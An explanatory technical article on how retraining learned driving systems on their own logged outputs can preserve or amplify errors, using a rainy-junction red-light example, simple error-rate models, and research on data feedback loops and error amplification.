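# Error feedback loops in deployed learned driving systems

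## How learned driving systems are run, logged and retrained

A learned driving system is software that drives a vehicle, or helps a person drive it, and learns at least part of its behaviour from data. Developers run such systems in robotaxis and private cars, record what happens on the road, and use the records to train the next version. By August 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's autonomous mileage far exceeds its manual mileage. A growing share of the potential training data therefore records the system's own driving.

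### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the four modules into which engineers have traditionally divided the driving task. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its path and timing. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

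A modular system keeps these four separate, so engineers can debug or replace one without changing the rest. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that, because of this separation, a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

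The alternative is a single network that runs from sensor data to a trajectory, or even to the steering command. An early design, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) uses as its example, takes in a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and outputs an action. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all developing such "end-to-end" systems. According to the survey, the term has become overloaded, since many systems called end-to-end still have internal structure, but in all of them training shapes every part around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design is somewhere in between, because Waymo trains the parts jointly but also has them output explicit objects and road layouts.

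A driving system's architecture affects what engineers can later find in its records. A modular system produces intermediate results, such as "red light ahead", which they can store and check. A pure end-to-end network may leave them with only the sensor data and a trajectory. Japan raised a version of this problem in October 2026 in a paper for the UN group that drafts rules on automated driving. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle-regulation documents, the concerns about end-to-end systems include limited visibility into decisions and difficulty finding root causes after an accident.

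A *learned component* is any part whose behaviour comes from training, whether it is a small object detector or a network that handles the whole driving task. Many systems also have a *rule-based layer*, a set of hand-written checks that can change or replace a learned component's output. This layer fits naturally between planning and control, where it can inspect a trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's validation layer sits there and checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, blocking it if necessary. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so it serves the same purpose as a rule-based layer but is not purely hand-written. The balance between rules and learning has shifted over time. In 2018 Waymo's planner used some machine learning but was still mostly rule-based, according to The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human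 driving*.

At every moment, a system with such a layer has a *proposed output*, which the learned component produces before any correction, and an *executed output*, which the vehicle acts on. The two are usually identical. An *override* occurs when a rule, a human driver or a remote operator replaces the proposed output with a different one. Remote staff do not always override the output. A British paper of October 2026 in the GlobalAutoRegs index distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person performs the driving task, from remote assistance, in which that person supplies information and the system continues to drive.

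The following example is used from here on. A car approaches a junction in heavy rain. Water on the lens blurs the camera image, and the detector, the learned component that finds traffic lights, misses a red light. The planner receives no report of a red light, so its proposed output is to drive on. The car also has radar, which fails in different conditions from the camera. Waymo notes that cameras can read the colour of a signal, while radar tracks the speed of objects through rain and fog. A hand-written rule compares the proposed path with the radar tracks, finds cross traffic moving through the junction, and overrides the planner, so the executed output is to stop.

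### How the components learn

In *supervised learning*, developers give a network many inputs, each with a *label*, which is the answer that training treats as correct for that input. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. Suppose that the detector, shown the rainy image, gives a probability of 0.3 that a red light is present. If the label is "red light", the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, and training pushes that probability up. If the label is "no red light", the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and training pushes it further down. Training does not check the label against the actual street, so it moves the network toward a false label as readily as toward a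 true one.

*Imitation learning* applies the same idea to driving decisions, using whatever the expert driver did in a situation as the label. Human driving supplies these labels, so nobody has to add them separately. In 2018, Waymo researchers trained a network named ChauffeurNet this way on about 60 days of real driving, some 30 million examples. The Register reported that the network handled stop signs and traffic lights properly but often got stuck behind parked cars and sometimes crashed into them. The weakness came from the recordings, which held few examples of how to recover because people rarely leave the road or come close to a collision. The researchers then added synthetic disturbances to the recorded drives, such as sudden shifts in the car's position, so that the network also had to learn to recover.

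*Reinforcement learning* works without a correct answer for each input. The system tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the results, and training makes actions that lead to high scores more likely. For example, a planner might receive a score of minus ten for an attempt without being given the correct action, such as stopping. Early attempts can go badly wrong, so developers have a strong reason to keep this trial and error off public roads. Waymo runs it in a simulator, where a separate evaluation model, the Critic, helps judge the driving.

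### One update cycle

An update starts with ordinary driving, during which the vehicles run a released version of the software and record a *log* of the sensor data, the outputs, any overrides and what happened next. The choice of what to store limits every later step. If the software keeps only the executed output, the log records the rainy junction as an uneventful stop, and nobody can later discover that the planner had proposed to drive on.

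Engineers then select cases, because most driving is routine and adds little to training. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says in an older description of its process that one more example of an ordinary sedan barely improves a detector, while a single example of a racing trike may improve it considerably. Engineers can search the logs by the features of a scene, or leave much of the search to software like Waymo's Critic. Overrides are obvious cases to search for, because in each one a person or a rule contradicted the learned component.

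The selected cases need labels. Human annotators can mark each light in the images as red or green. An auto-labeller can do the same work faster. It is typically a larger model that runs in a data centre and doesn't have to answer within a fraction of a second. To save effort, a developer can also keep the system's own earlier output as the label, which produces *self-labelled data*. These methods can give different labels for the same blurred image.

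When engineers retrain the network, they usually mix the new cases with old ones, because a network trained on the new cases alone tends to lose some of its earlier abilities. The model they train first may be too large to run in a car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and installs the student in the vehicle.

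The new version then has to pass tests, most of them in simulation. The simplest test replays a recorded drive, but the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the new version does. If the new version brakes for the red light two seconds earlier than the old one did, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives through the braking vehicle. Waymo considers replay insufficient for this reason and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that can start from a real event and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. According to Motional's description, the retrained model has to do better on both a test set for the specific problem and the general test set, which guards against a repair that damages something else.

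If the results are good enough, the developer releases the new version to the fleet. The developer then uses logs from the cars running it to make the next update.

### Central retraining and learning on the vehicle

In the cycle above, all learning happens in a data centre between releases. The car's parameters are fixed while it drives, so missing a red light on Monday does not change how the same software responds on Tuesday. Saying that cars "learn from every mile" can wrongly suggest *online learning*, in which a vehicle adjusts its own parameters while in use.

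Waymo's two posts support the picture of central retraining. The 2025 post describes a fixed sequence: the Critic flags poor driving, the developers generate better alternatives as training data, the simulator tests the result, and the new version reaches the road only after the safety review has found no unreasonable risk. The 2026 post describes the same sequence more briefly. Neither post states outright that the cars do not learn as they drive, but this is a fairly safe inference, because a change that a car made to itself on the street would skip the safety review that Waymo requires before deployment. The inference relies on Waymo's own publicity and does not show how Tesla or Wayve organise their updates.

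Regulation pushes the other developers in the same direction. The clearest text is UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from the UN body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Some participants in these talks have wanted to go further:

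- The international motoring federation, in slides by FIA (2021), listed among its minimum requirements "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed".
- An expert from the UN's telecommunication agency advised the responsible working party in 2023 to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles, according to its report in GlobalAutoRegs.
- The carmakers' association OICA took a procedural line in the discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval of its own wherever the software matters for the approval of the vehicle.

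The 2024 document is guidance and contains no general ban, but a car that rewrote its own certified functions every few minutes would be hard to reconcile with it. In June 2026, the UN forum that produced the document adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

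Researchers have also explored training without a central server. *What's the Word on the Street?* describes a scheme named Cached-DFL, in which each vehicle trains a model locally, swaps models with other vehicles that come within 100 metres, keeps up to ten of the models it has received, and updates its own every 120 seconds. An error could spread from car to car through such a fleet, with no central point at which anyone could stop it.

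Central retraining lets engineers inspect the labels before training and test the model before release. Every car that installs the update receives the same parameters, so the quality of the labels, such as those for red lights, affects the whole fleet at the next release.

### The red light in the log

After a car stops safely at a rainy junction and its log reaches the data centre, engineers have to decide which answer to store as correct.

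For the planner, the engineers have two candidate decisions, driving on or stopping, and stopping was clearly better. For the detector, the log holds only one output, no red light, which is false. The rule reacted to crossing cars and did not identify the signal's colour, so the correct image label has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from an annotator who looks at frames recorded before the lens got wet. A pipeline that copies its labels from the detector's stored output will add the mistake to the training data, while one that copies the executed output will train the planner to stop but leave the detector unchanged. With an end-to-end network, the log may have no separate entry for the light, only a trajectory that ends at the stop line. If the engineers use the scene for reinforcement learning, they have to decide whether to penalise the missed light or count the scene as a safe stop.

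When developers retrain a driving system on logs of its own driving, the training data can include its mistakes as correct examples. If the system missed a red light, for example, the next version may make the same mistake. That version then produces the next set of logs, so an uncaught mistake can enter the training data again with each release.

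## The error feedback loop as an argument, and the failures it is confused with

An *error feedback loop* is a cycle in which a driving system's errors become labels, and retraining on those labels preserves or increases the errors. The labels have to be part of the cause. If engineers never retrain a detector on wet-lens images, it will keep missing red lights through a wet lens, but this is not a loop. To tell these cases apart, engineers could train the next version twice, once with the suspect records and once without them. If the version trained with them misses more red lights, there is a loop.

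### Earlier versions of the idea

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2015 by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the general problem that machine-learning systems in live use often influence their own behaviour as they update. The paper calls this a direct feedback loop when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and a hidden feedback loop when two systems influence each other through the world. Its example of a hidden loop is a pair of stock-market models at different investment companies, where a bug in one model changes how the other buys. Two robotaxi operators could create a similar loop if each trained its planner on encounters with the other's hesitant cars at a junction. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when updates are infrequent.

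An error feedback loop differs from a direct loop in this sense because it affects the labels on a model's training examples rather than which examples reach the model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) comes closer to describing an error feedback loop, with a formal model of a system whose outputs are recorded and later used as training data in place of human annotations.

The most useful definition here comes from research on intensive care. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated clinicians who fully trust a model's predictions and found that its false alarms multiplied with each update. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same group named the effect "error amplification" and defined it exactly. The paper's introduction mentions autonomous vehicles, but its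 experiments do not involve them. Under the definition, the recorded label is correct whenever the model's output is correct. When the output is wrong, it replaces the true label with probability p. The analysis lets only false alarms do this, but the same reasoning applies to misses. At the rainy junction, the true label is "red light", the detector's output is "no red light", and p is the probability that the miss reaches the training set uncorrected.

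The group sets p to 1 for fully autonomous decisions, as a worst case. This value doesn't carry over directly to driverless cars. In the hospital example, a model wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill, clinicians switch to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result, so the error creates its own supporting evidence. If a detector misses a red light, the light is still red, and an annotator can read its colour from earlier frames. In a driving programme, p depends on how developers produce labels, and it can be low even when nobody is in the car.

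### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a loop runs as follows:

1. The learned component makes the same error when the same conditions return.
2. Developers use its logged output as the label.
3. No independent source corrects that label before training.
4. Among the training examples from those conditions, the wrong labels weigh enough to shape the new version's answer.
5. The new version goes on the road, and its outputs fill the next log.

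The conclusion is that the error persists or grows from one release to the next. Each premise can be false, and a developer can prevent the loop by making just one of them reliably false.

Errors can recur even though no two traffic scenes are identical, because different scenes can share a trigger such as a wet lens. A wet lens degrades the picture in much the same way each time, and every car in the fleet runs the same parameters, so one weakness can produce similar misses in hundreds of places. The premise that errors recur would be false for errors with no common trigger. Many mistakes are one-off glitches, such as a reflection that hides a signal for a single frame, and each leaves one bad label among millions. The premise would also become false if the trigger disappeared, for example because the developer fitted wipers to the cameras.

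The premise that logged outputs are used as labels is more contestable, since a competent developer knows that a detector's output can be wrong. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "data flywheel", a pipeline that finds mispredictions and labelling errors in production, has them relabelled, and retrains the model on the updated data. A pipeline that relabelled everything would make the premise false, but this one relabels only the cases it flags, so a missed light that nobody notices is not relabelled. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, finds that robots have labelled their own experience most successfully where success is easy to detect, as when a gripper can sense whether it is holding an object. For other tasks, developers need human annotators or trained models to judge the result. A car that has crossed a junction without incident has no comparably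 easy way to detect whether the light was red.

Logged outputs can also become labels without anyone deciding to use them that way. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that quietly take a model's output from files or logs and use it as their own input. A team building a map of traffic signals might train on the detector's stored outputs because they are the easiest data to get, unaware that no one has checked them.

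Even where a pipeline starts from the system's own outputs, someone may correct them in time. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a method for improving driving data and models together, sends prediction errors and incorrect rule judgments to human reviewers, who decide what needs correcting and update the records, the annotation model or the rules. This breaks the loop for every error that reaches the reviewers, provided their judgment is independent of the system's. A reviewer who sees a blurred image with "no red light" already filled in may just accept it. Adam and colleagues describe this problem in clinicians, whose opinion is no longer reliable once they have seen the prediction, and propose also recording their opinion beforehand. A second network may be no better if it works from the same camera images and fails on the same ones. The premise that errors go uncorrected is false when the check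 fails in different circumstances from the detector, for example when an annotator reads the light from earlier, dry frames.

Developers with years of correctly labelled recordings might still expect a few bad labels to make no difference. Suppose that a training set holds 10,000 images of red lights, that 100 of them come from wet lenses, and that 60 of those 100 carry the detector's false answer. Only 0.6% of all the labels are wrong, but among the wet-lens images the figure is 60%. Let q be the share of labels that say "red light" in a given condition. If the network gives each image in that condition the probability r, its average logarithmic loss is

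−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

which is smallest when r = q. In the wet-lens images q is 0.4, so training pulls the network's answer toward 0.4, and a detector that reports a light only above 0.5 will miss it. Adding 100 correctly labelled wet-lens images would raise q to 0.7 and make the premise false.

This calculation treats the wet-lens images in isolation. A real network would also apply some of what it learned from the other 9,900 images, which may keep its answer higher. The risk is greatest in rare conditions, where correct labels are already scarce. Adam and colleagues find that the risk rises when developers discard their older, clean data.

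One objection is that developers test each new version before release, so a version that misses more red lights should never reach the road. This is a good objection if the test labels come from outside the loop. The cycle in *Physical AI* therefore includes an evaluation set from conditions that training never sees. If the test cases come from the same self-labelled logs, a version that has learned to miss red lights will match its test labels, and its score can rise as its driving gets worse.

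The kind of test also matters. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports on AutoVLA, a driving model that received further training in an open-loop setting, where its decisions did not affect what it saw next. After this training, its pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop evaluation rose from 0.356 to 0.749. Further training in the closed loop lowered the rate to 0.123. This shows that improvement in one kind of test can accompany much worse driving in another, though it was not an error feedback loop.

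A working rule-based layer does not break the cycle either. The rule may stop the car at every rainy junction, so that no accident draws attention to the problem, while the log still records the detector's output as "no red light".

Together, the premises better support the claim that the error persists than the claim that it grows. If the detector already misses every red light through a wet lens, it can't miss more of them. The error can grow only if occasional misses become regular or misses begin in new conditions, such as light drizzle.

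### Storing an error is not the same as teaching it

In this argument, the harm comes from the pipeline using the detector's mistaken output as a training label, not from keeping a record of the mistake. Suppose the archive holds the blurred image, the detector's output of "no red light", and a separate label of "red light". Training on that label raises the probability of the right answer, and engineers can use the stored mistake to see where the detector needs improvement.

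*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a well-known training method that depends on storing the situations a learner's mistakes produce. The learner first trains on an expert's driving. It then drives for itself, and the procedure records every situation the learner reaches, including those it reached by driving badly. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. These pairs are added to the earlier data, the learner trains on the whole collection, and the procedure repeats. The learner's mistakes determine which situations enter the data, but its actions are never used as labels.

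*Agentic Routing* (2026), a paper by TokenRhythm Technologies, applies a similar separation outside driving. Its software chooses a language model for each step of a task and logs every choice as an action, along with its outcome and cost. The labels come from checks on the result. A driving log could work the same way, with "drive on" recorded as the planner's proposal and the near-conflict with cross traffic as the result.

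### Compounding error

DAgger was a response to a different problem, which people easily mistake for the error feedback loop because in both cases one mistake leads to more. A planner that has learned from good human drivers might drift 30 centimetres toward the kerb. Like ChauffeurNet's recordings, its training data hold few examples of recovery, so its next steering command is less reliable and may take it further off line. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, after which the learner may get up to T further steps wrong. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, mistakes that did not affect later steps would average 0.1 per drive, while the T²ε bound is 10.

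DAgger reduces this growth from quadratic to roughly linear in T under the conditions of its analysis, because the learner also gets the expert's answer for unfamiliar situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that the problem seems milder when the learner picks from a fixed set of actions, where a different loss may be enough to remove the extra error on long tasks. Steering varies continuously, however, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some apparently harmless continuous tasks, the learner's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

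The whole process can happen in a single drive, with fixed parameters and perfectly labelled training data. An error feedback loop needs at least one retraining. The drift toward the kerb would start such a loop if developers added that drive to the imitation data with the car's own steering labelled as correct.

### Causal confusion

A network can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a much-used example. A network learns to brake from camera images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. The indicator predicts the driver's braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off unless the network has already braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

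The car's own past motion can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulation based on a video game, where two networks differed only in whether they received the car's recent path as input. The network that received it predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove much worse, covering about half the distance and averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Cars usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can score well on prediction by copying recent motion while making little use of information about the road.

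The problem persists in end-to-end systems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that "drive by inertia", relying so heavily on the car's own speed and motion that they may continue toward a sudden obstacle. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites findings that a model can reach competitive driving scores from the car's own state and navigation commands alone. *CausalVAD* (2026) tests for this shortcut by feeding its planner a false speed, either zero or 100 metres per second, that contradicts the visible motion.

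Relabelling would not fix this, because the labels were already correct. De Haan and colleagues instead propose experiments that separate causes from correlates, such as letting candidate policies drive or asking an expert about situations where the policies disagree. Causal confusion can still produce the errors that a loop reinforces. A planner that habitually maintains its speed makes the same kind of error under the same conditions, and if its decisions become labels, the next planner has even more examples of maintaining speed to learn from.

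### Random label noise

Random label noise also produces wrong labels, but they follow no pattern. A tired annotator who occasionally clicks "green" instead of "red" is as likely to do so on a sunny day as in the rain. If the 60 wrong labels from the earlier example were spread randomly across all 10,000 red-light images, on average fewer than one would fall among the 100 wet-lens images. About 99% of the labels on those images would still be correct, and the network would still learn to report the light's actual color.

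In an error feedback loop, the model's weaknesses determine where the wrong labels fall. These labels are also harder to find, because they agree with one another and with the model's existing predictions. When Adam and colleagues tested several methods for detecting bad labels, the methods were worse at detecting labels the model had corrupted than random errors, and on one dataset they did no better than chance. A developer who has measured how well a pipeline tolerates annotators' mistakes therefore still knows little about how well it tolerates its own detector's misses.

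### Performative prediction

A prediction can change the event it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the theory of this effect in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast that a road will be quiet can turn out wrong because it draws drivers onto the road. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a planner predicts that a car in the next lane will give way, moves over, and the other driver brakes to avoid a collision. The label "gave way" is then accurate, although the planner's move helped to cause the braking. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that such effects arise whenever a model's predictions concern people, which would include forecasts of what other drivers will do.

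The mathematics covers both this case and the error feedback loop. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once developers deploy it. Each retraining picks the parameters that perform best on the data produced under the previous version:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the loss on D(θₖ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data from its own deployment gives no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never provide evidence against the model, even if a better one exists. They also give conditions under which retraining is guaranteed to settle at a single stable point. The data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and the loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with one lowest point. The loss of a deep driving network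 is not normally strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Stability also doesn't show that a model is good. For example, a detector that always misses wet-lens red lights could be perfectly stable when retrained on its own labels.

The two cases differ in whether the label is true. It is true for the other driver, who did give way, but false for the traffic light, which was red when the detector reported otherwise. An annotator with better images can correct the traffic light label, but even careful annotation cannot show what the other driver would have done if the planner had stayed in its lane.

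Correct predictions can also cause feedback problems. Suppose a car predicts a collision, brakes, and avoids it. If training uses "no collision" as the label, the prediction looks like a false alarm, and the next version may brake less readily. Adam and colleagues don't count such cases as error amplification, because they begin with a correct prediction and need different remedies.

### Hard cases

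The definition also depends on what counts as an error. A useful definition has to compare a decision with what a competent driver would have done in the same conditions, because a bad decision can have a harmless outcome. Suppose that the car misses the red light and drives through an empty junction. The radar finds no cross traffic, so the rule does not intervene, and the log shows a smooth crossing. The decision was still an error, and the same decision could kill someone an hour later. It is especially likely to enter the training data because neither an override nor a bad outcome drew attention to it. Labels based on results work well when bad choices reliably produce bad results, but they would record this crossing as good driving.

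A needlessly cautious stop is easier to overlook. A planner brakes for steam rising from a manhole, then moves on, and nobody is hurt. If training treats the stop as correct, later versions may stop for steam more often. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* treats stalling as a fault to be reduced while keeping collision avoidance relatively high, which is a sensible standard here. An annotator can recognise steam in the image. If the car stopped because a parked van hid a crossing, there may be nothing in the image to recognise, and the log has no record of what would have happened if the car had continued. This is closer to the hospital example, where the decision removes the evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. An unnecessary stop isn't always an error, either. If the detector fails to read a traffic light through a wet lens, the planner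 may be right to stop, even if the light turns out to be green.

In the last case, the override replaces a correct decision by the learned component with a wrong one. The planner proposes to stop at a red light, but a safety driver thinks the light has changed and presses the accelerator. If the pipeline copies the executed output as a training label, it trains the planner on the driver's mistake. At first this is a bad label from outside the system. It becomes an error feedback loop if the retrained planner starts to run such lights by itself and the pipeline labels those decisions as correct too.

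If a faulty rule made the override, the error came from the system, and the definition applies from the first retraining. A faulty rule may also do more damage than a careless driver, because it runs in every car and gives the same wrong answer whenever its conditions are met. *DriveFoundry* therefore lets reviewers change the rule as well as the record.

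## How repeated retraining can amplify an error

An error feedback loop can keep an error at the same level for years or multiply it within a few releases. A short formula with invented numbers illustrates what separates the two cases.

### A small model

Let e be the share of decisions that the present version gets wrong, and b the share that a new version would get wrong even with clean labels. Let c be the share of the training data whose labels come from an independent source, such as an annotator who never sees the system's output. The remaining data are self-labelled, and p is again the probability that an error enters the training set uncorrected. The next version's error rate is then

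e_next = b + (1 − c) p e.

The last term represents the errors carried over in one update. Self-labelled data make up a share 1 − c of the training set. The present version got a share e of those labels wrong, and a share p of the wrong ones were not corrected, so a share (1 − c)pe of all the labels is false. The formula assumes that the new version reproduces this share of errors in its own answers, in addition to the mistakes it would have made anyway.

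The rate comes to rest when e_next equals e. Setting e = b + (1 − c)pe and solving for e gives the resting point:

e* = b / (1 − (1 − c) p).

The table starts from a version trained on clean labels, with b at 2%.

| Retrainings | c = 20%, p = 1 | c = 20%, p = 0.1 | c = 0, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.16% | 4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.17% | 6% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 2.17% | 12% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.17% | 22% |
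| Resting point | 10% | 2.17% | none |

When every error enters the training set and a fifth of the labels are independent, the error rate eventually rises to five times its starting value. About half of that rise happens in the first three retrainings. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, the loop raises the error rate only slightly. With no independent labels and no correction, each release adds another two percentage points to the error rate. The formula would eventually give a rate above 100%, so it makes sense only while error rates are low.

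It also adds the copied errors to the new ones, which is correct only if they occur in different cases. If each version makes exactly the same mistakes as its predecessor, the error rate stays at 2%.

The values of c and p also vary between conditions, so in rain, the loop may behave as in the last column of the table even if a fifth of all images have independent labels.

### Copying the mix of labels or following the majority

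According to the formula, if 30% of the labels for some kind of scene are wrong, the new version answers wrongly in about 30% of such scenes. Many networks instead output the single most probable answer, like the detector with the 0.5 cut-off in the earlier wet-lens example. If such a network can't distinguish scenes of one kind from each other, it gets all of them right when fewer than half of their labels are wrong, and all of them wrong when more than half are.

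Suppose the present detector misses every red light seen through a wet lens. The share of wrong labels for those images is then (1 − c)p, or 56% if c is 20% and p is 0.7. A network that learns the majority label will keep missing every light after each retraining. A network that reproduces the mix of labels will miss 58% of the lights after one retraining (the 56% plus its own 2%), 34% after the second and 21% after the third, eventually settling near 4.5%. If better review lowers p to 0.6, the share of wrong labels drops to 48%, and the majority network recovers in a single release. A developer using the majority network could therefore improve the review process for a long time before seeing any effect on the error.

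Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the same contrast with photographs that could show either a doctor or a nurse, two-thirds of them labeled "nurse". A classifier that picks the more likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". Adding a batch of these as large as the original dataset raises the share of "nurse" labels from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its answers in proportion to the labels keeps the share at 67%, although it may be less useful as a classifier.

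It is unclear which description fits a driving network. Taori and Hashimoto draw on a 2020 conjecture called distributional generalisation. It holds that classifiers which fit their training labels exactly behave like samplers across groups of similar inputs, even though they always output their top answer. There is less reason to expect this of a network that does not fit its training labels exactly.

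### A limit on the drift

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far repeated retraining can push a model. In their setting, which they first described in 2022 and published in its final form in 2023, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with the current model's labels to a growing training set. They follow a statistic of the answers, such as the share that say "red light". The quantity δ is a cap on how far, on average, a model trained on the initial amount of data departs from its training labels in this statistic. If nᵢ is the size of the training set in round i, then after t rounds the expected gap between the true labels and the model's answers is at most

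[1 + Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (k/nᵢ) Πⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵗ (nⱼ − m)/nⱼ] δ ≤ ((m + k)/m) δ.

The independent share c is m/(m + k), so the right-hand side equals δ/c. The small model with p = 1 settles at b/c, so it has the same multiplier, 1/c. With 20% independent labels, that multiplier is five.

The bound holds for any number of rounds, but only if the proportion of human labels and the mix of inputs stay fixed, and δ does not increase as the dataset grows. If a robotaxi fleet expanded into a snowy city, its mix of inputs would change and the bound would no longer apply. The bound also concerns an average, in which opposite errors cancel. For example, a detector that misses ten red lights and reports ten that don't exist still gets the overall share of red lights right, despite making twenty errors.

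The drift can build up slowly. With 50,000 initial examples, 1,000 new human labels and 4,000 new model labels per round, the longer expression on the left comes to about 2.5δ after 90 rounds, only half the eventual limit. The old labels remain in the training set and slow the drift, but they don't lower the limit, because 80% of the new labels still come from the model.

Taori and Hashimoto used these sizes in an image-classification experiment in which half of the pictures showed dogs. Over the 90 rounds, the share of pictures classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When humans supplied half of the new labels, it rose by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy also improved, by 1.6% in the first case and 2.4% in the second, because the training set had grown tenfold. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore see steady progress while a bias gets worse. When Taori and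 Hashimoto kept the training set at its initial size, the drift was larger and came closer to the bound.

The result was much worse when the initial bias was strong. In photographs of activities that the dataset associates mostly with women, 70% of the labels were "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, that rate rose to 97% when humans supplied one-fifth of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. In categories that leaned male, the predictions moved toward "male" just as quickly.

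The drift can also exceed the bound if the model doesn't meet the bound's conditions. Taori and Hashimoto retrained a small language model on its own sentence completions and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model wrote by beam search, a method that looks for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per output, more than the bound allows. When it sampled words at random from the likely candidates, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. A planner that always outputs its best trajectory resembles beam search more than sampling, so the bound may not hold for it.

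### Error amplification in hospital, income and credit data

Adam and colleagues simulated the loop in more detail in 2020 and 2022. None of their experiments used driving data.

In the 2022 paper, as noted earlier, only a false alarm can corrupt a label, and it does so with probability p. The group applied this rule to three datasets:

- MIMIC-IV contains about 31,000 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with 48 features each. The model predicts whether the patient will die within the next 48 hours.
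- The income dataset describes 49,000 people by 14 features, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.
- The credit dataset holds 1,000 cases with 20 features, which the model sorts into good and bad risks.

In the hospital simulation, the first model trains on patients from 1996 to 1998. The group then updates it on each year's records, including the labels that its own false alarms have corrupted, and tests it on the following year's patients, up to 2019. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to one who survives. All three datasets are tables, far smaller and simpler than a stream of camera images, and most runs set p to 1, so the results are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size in a car.

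The 2020 paper, which also used MIMIC-IV, compared a model updated every year with one trained only once. The updated model did much better when labels stayed clean, but worse with the feedback loop in place. Adam and colleagues also found that a model can get worse without its AUC falling. In one run of 50 updates, the AUC stayed level while the false-alarm rate kept climbing. The model still ranked the patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold between the two predictions had moved. Similarly, a detector could report fewer red lights and still pass a test of whether it scores them above other objects.

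A classifier produces a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the score counts as a positive answer. The 2022 paper first used the threshold with the best initial F1 score, which weighs false alarms against misses. The false-alarm rates were 19% on the hospital data, 12% on incomes and 36% on credit. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score cut the hospital rate to 9%, and the model did better on average from 2002 onwards. This remedy would probably help less in driving. In the simulation, only false alarms can corrupt a label, so developers can reduce them by accepting more misses without corrupting other labels. A driving log can preserve both missed lights and needless stops, and a threshold that reduces one usually increases the other.

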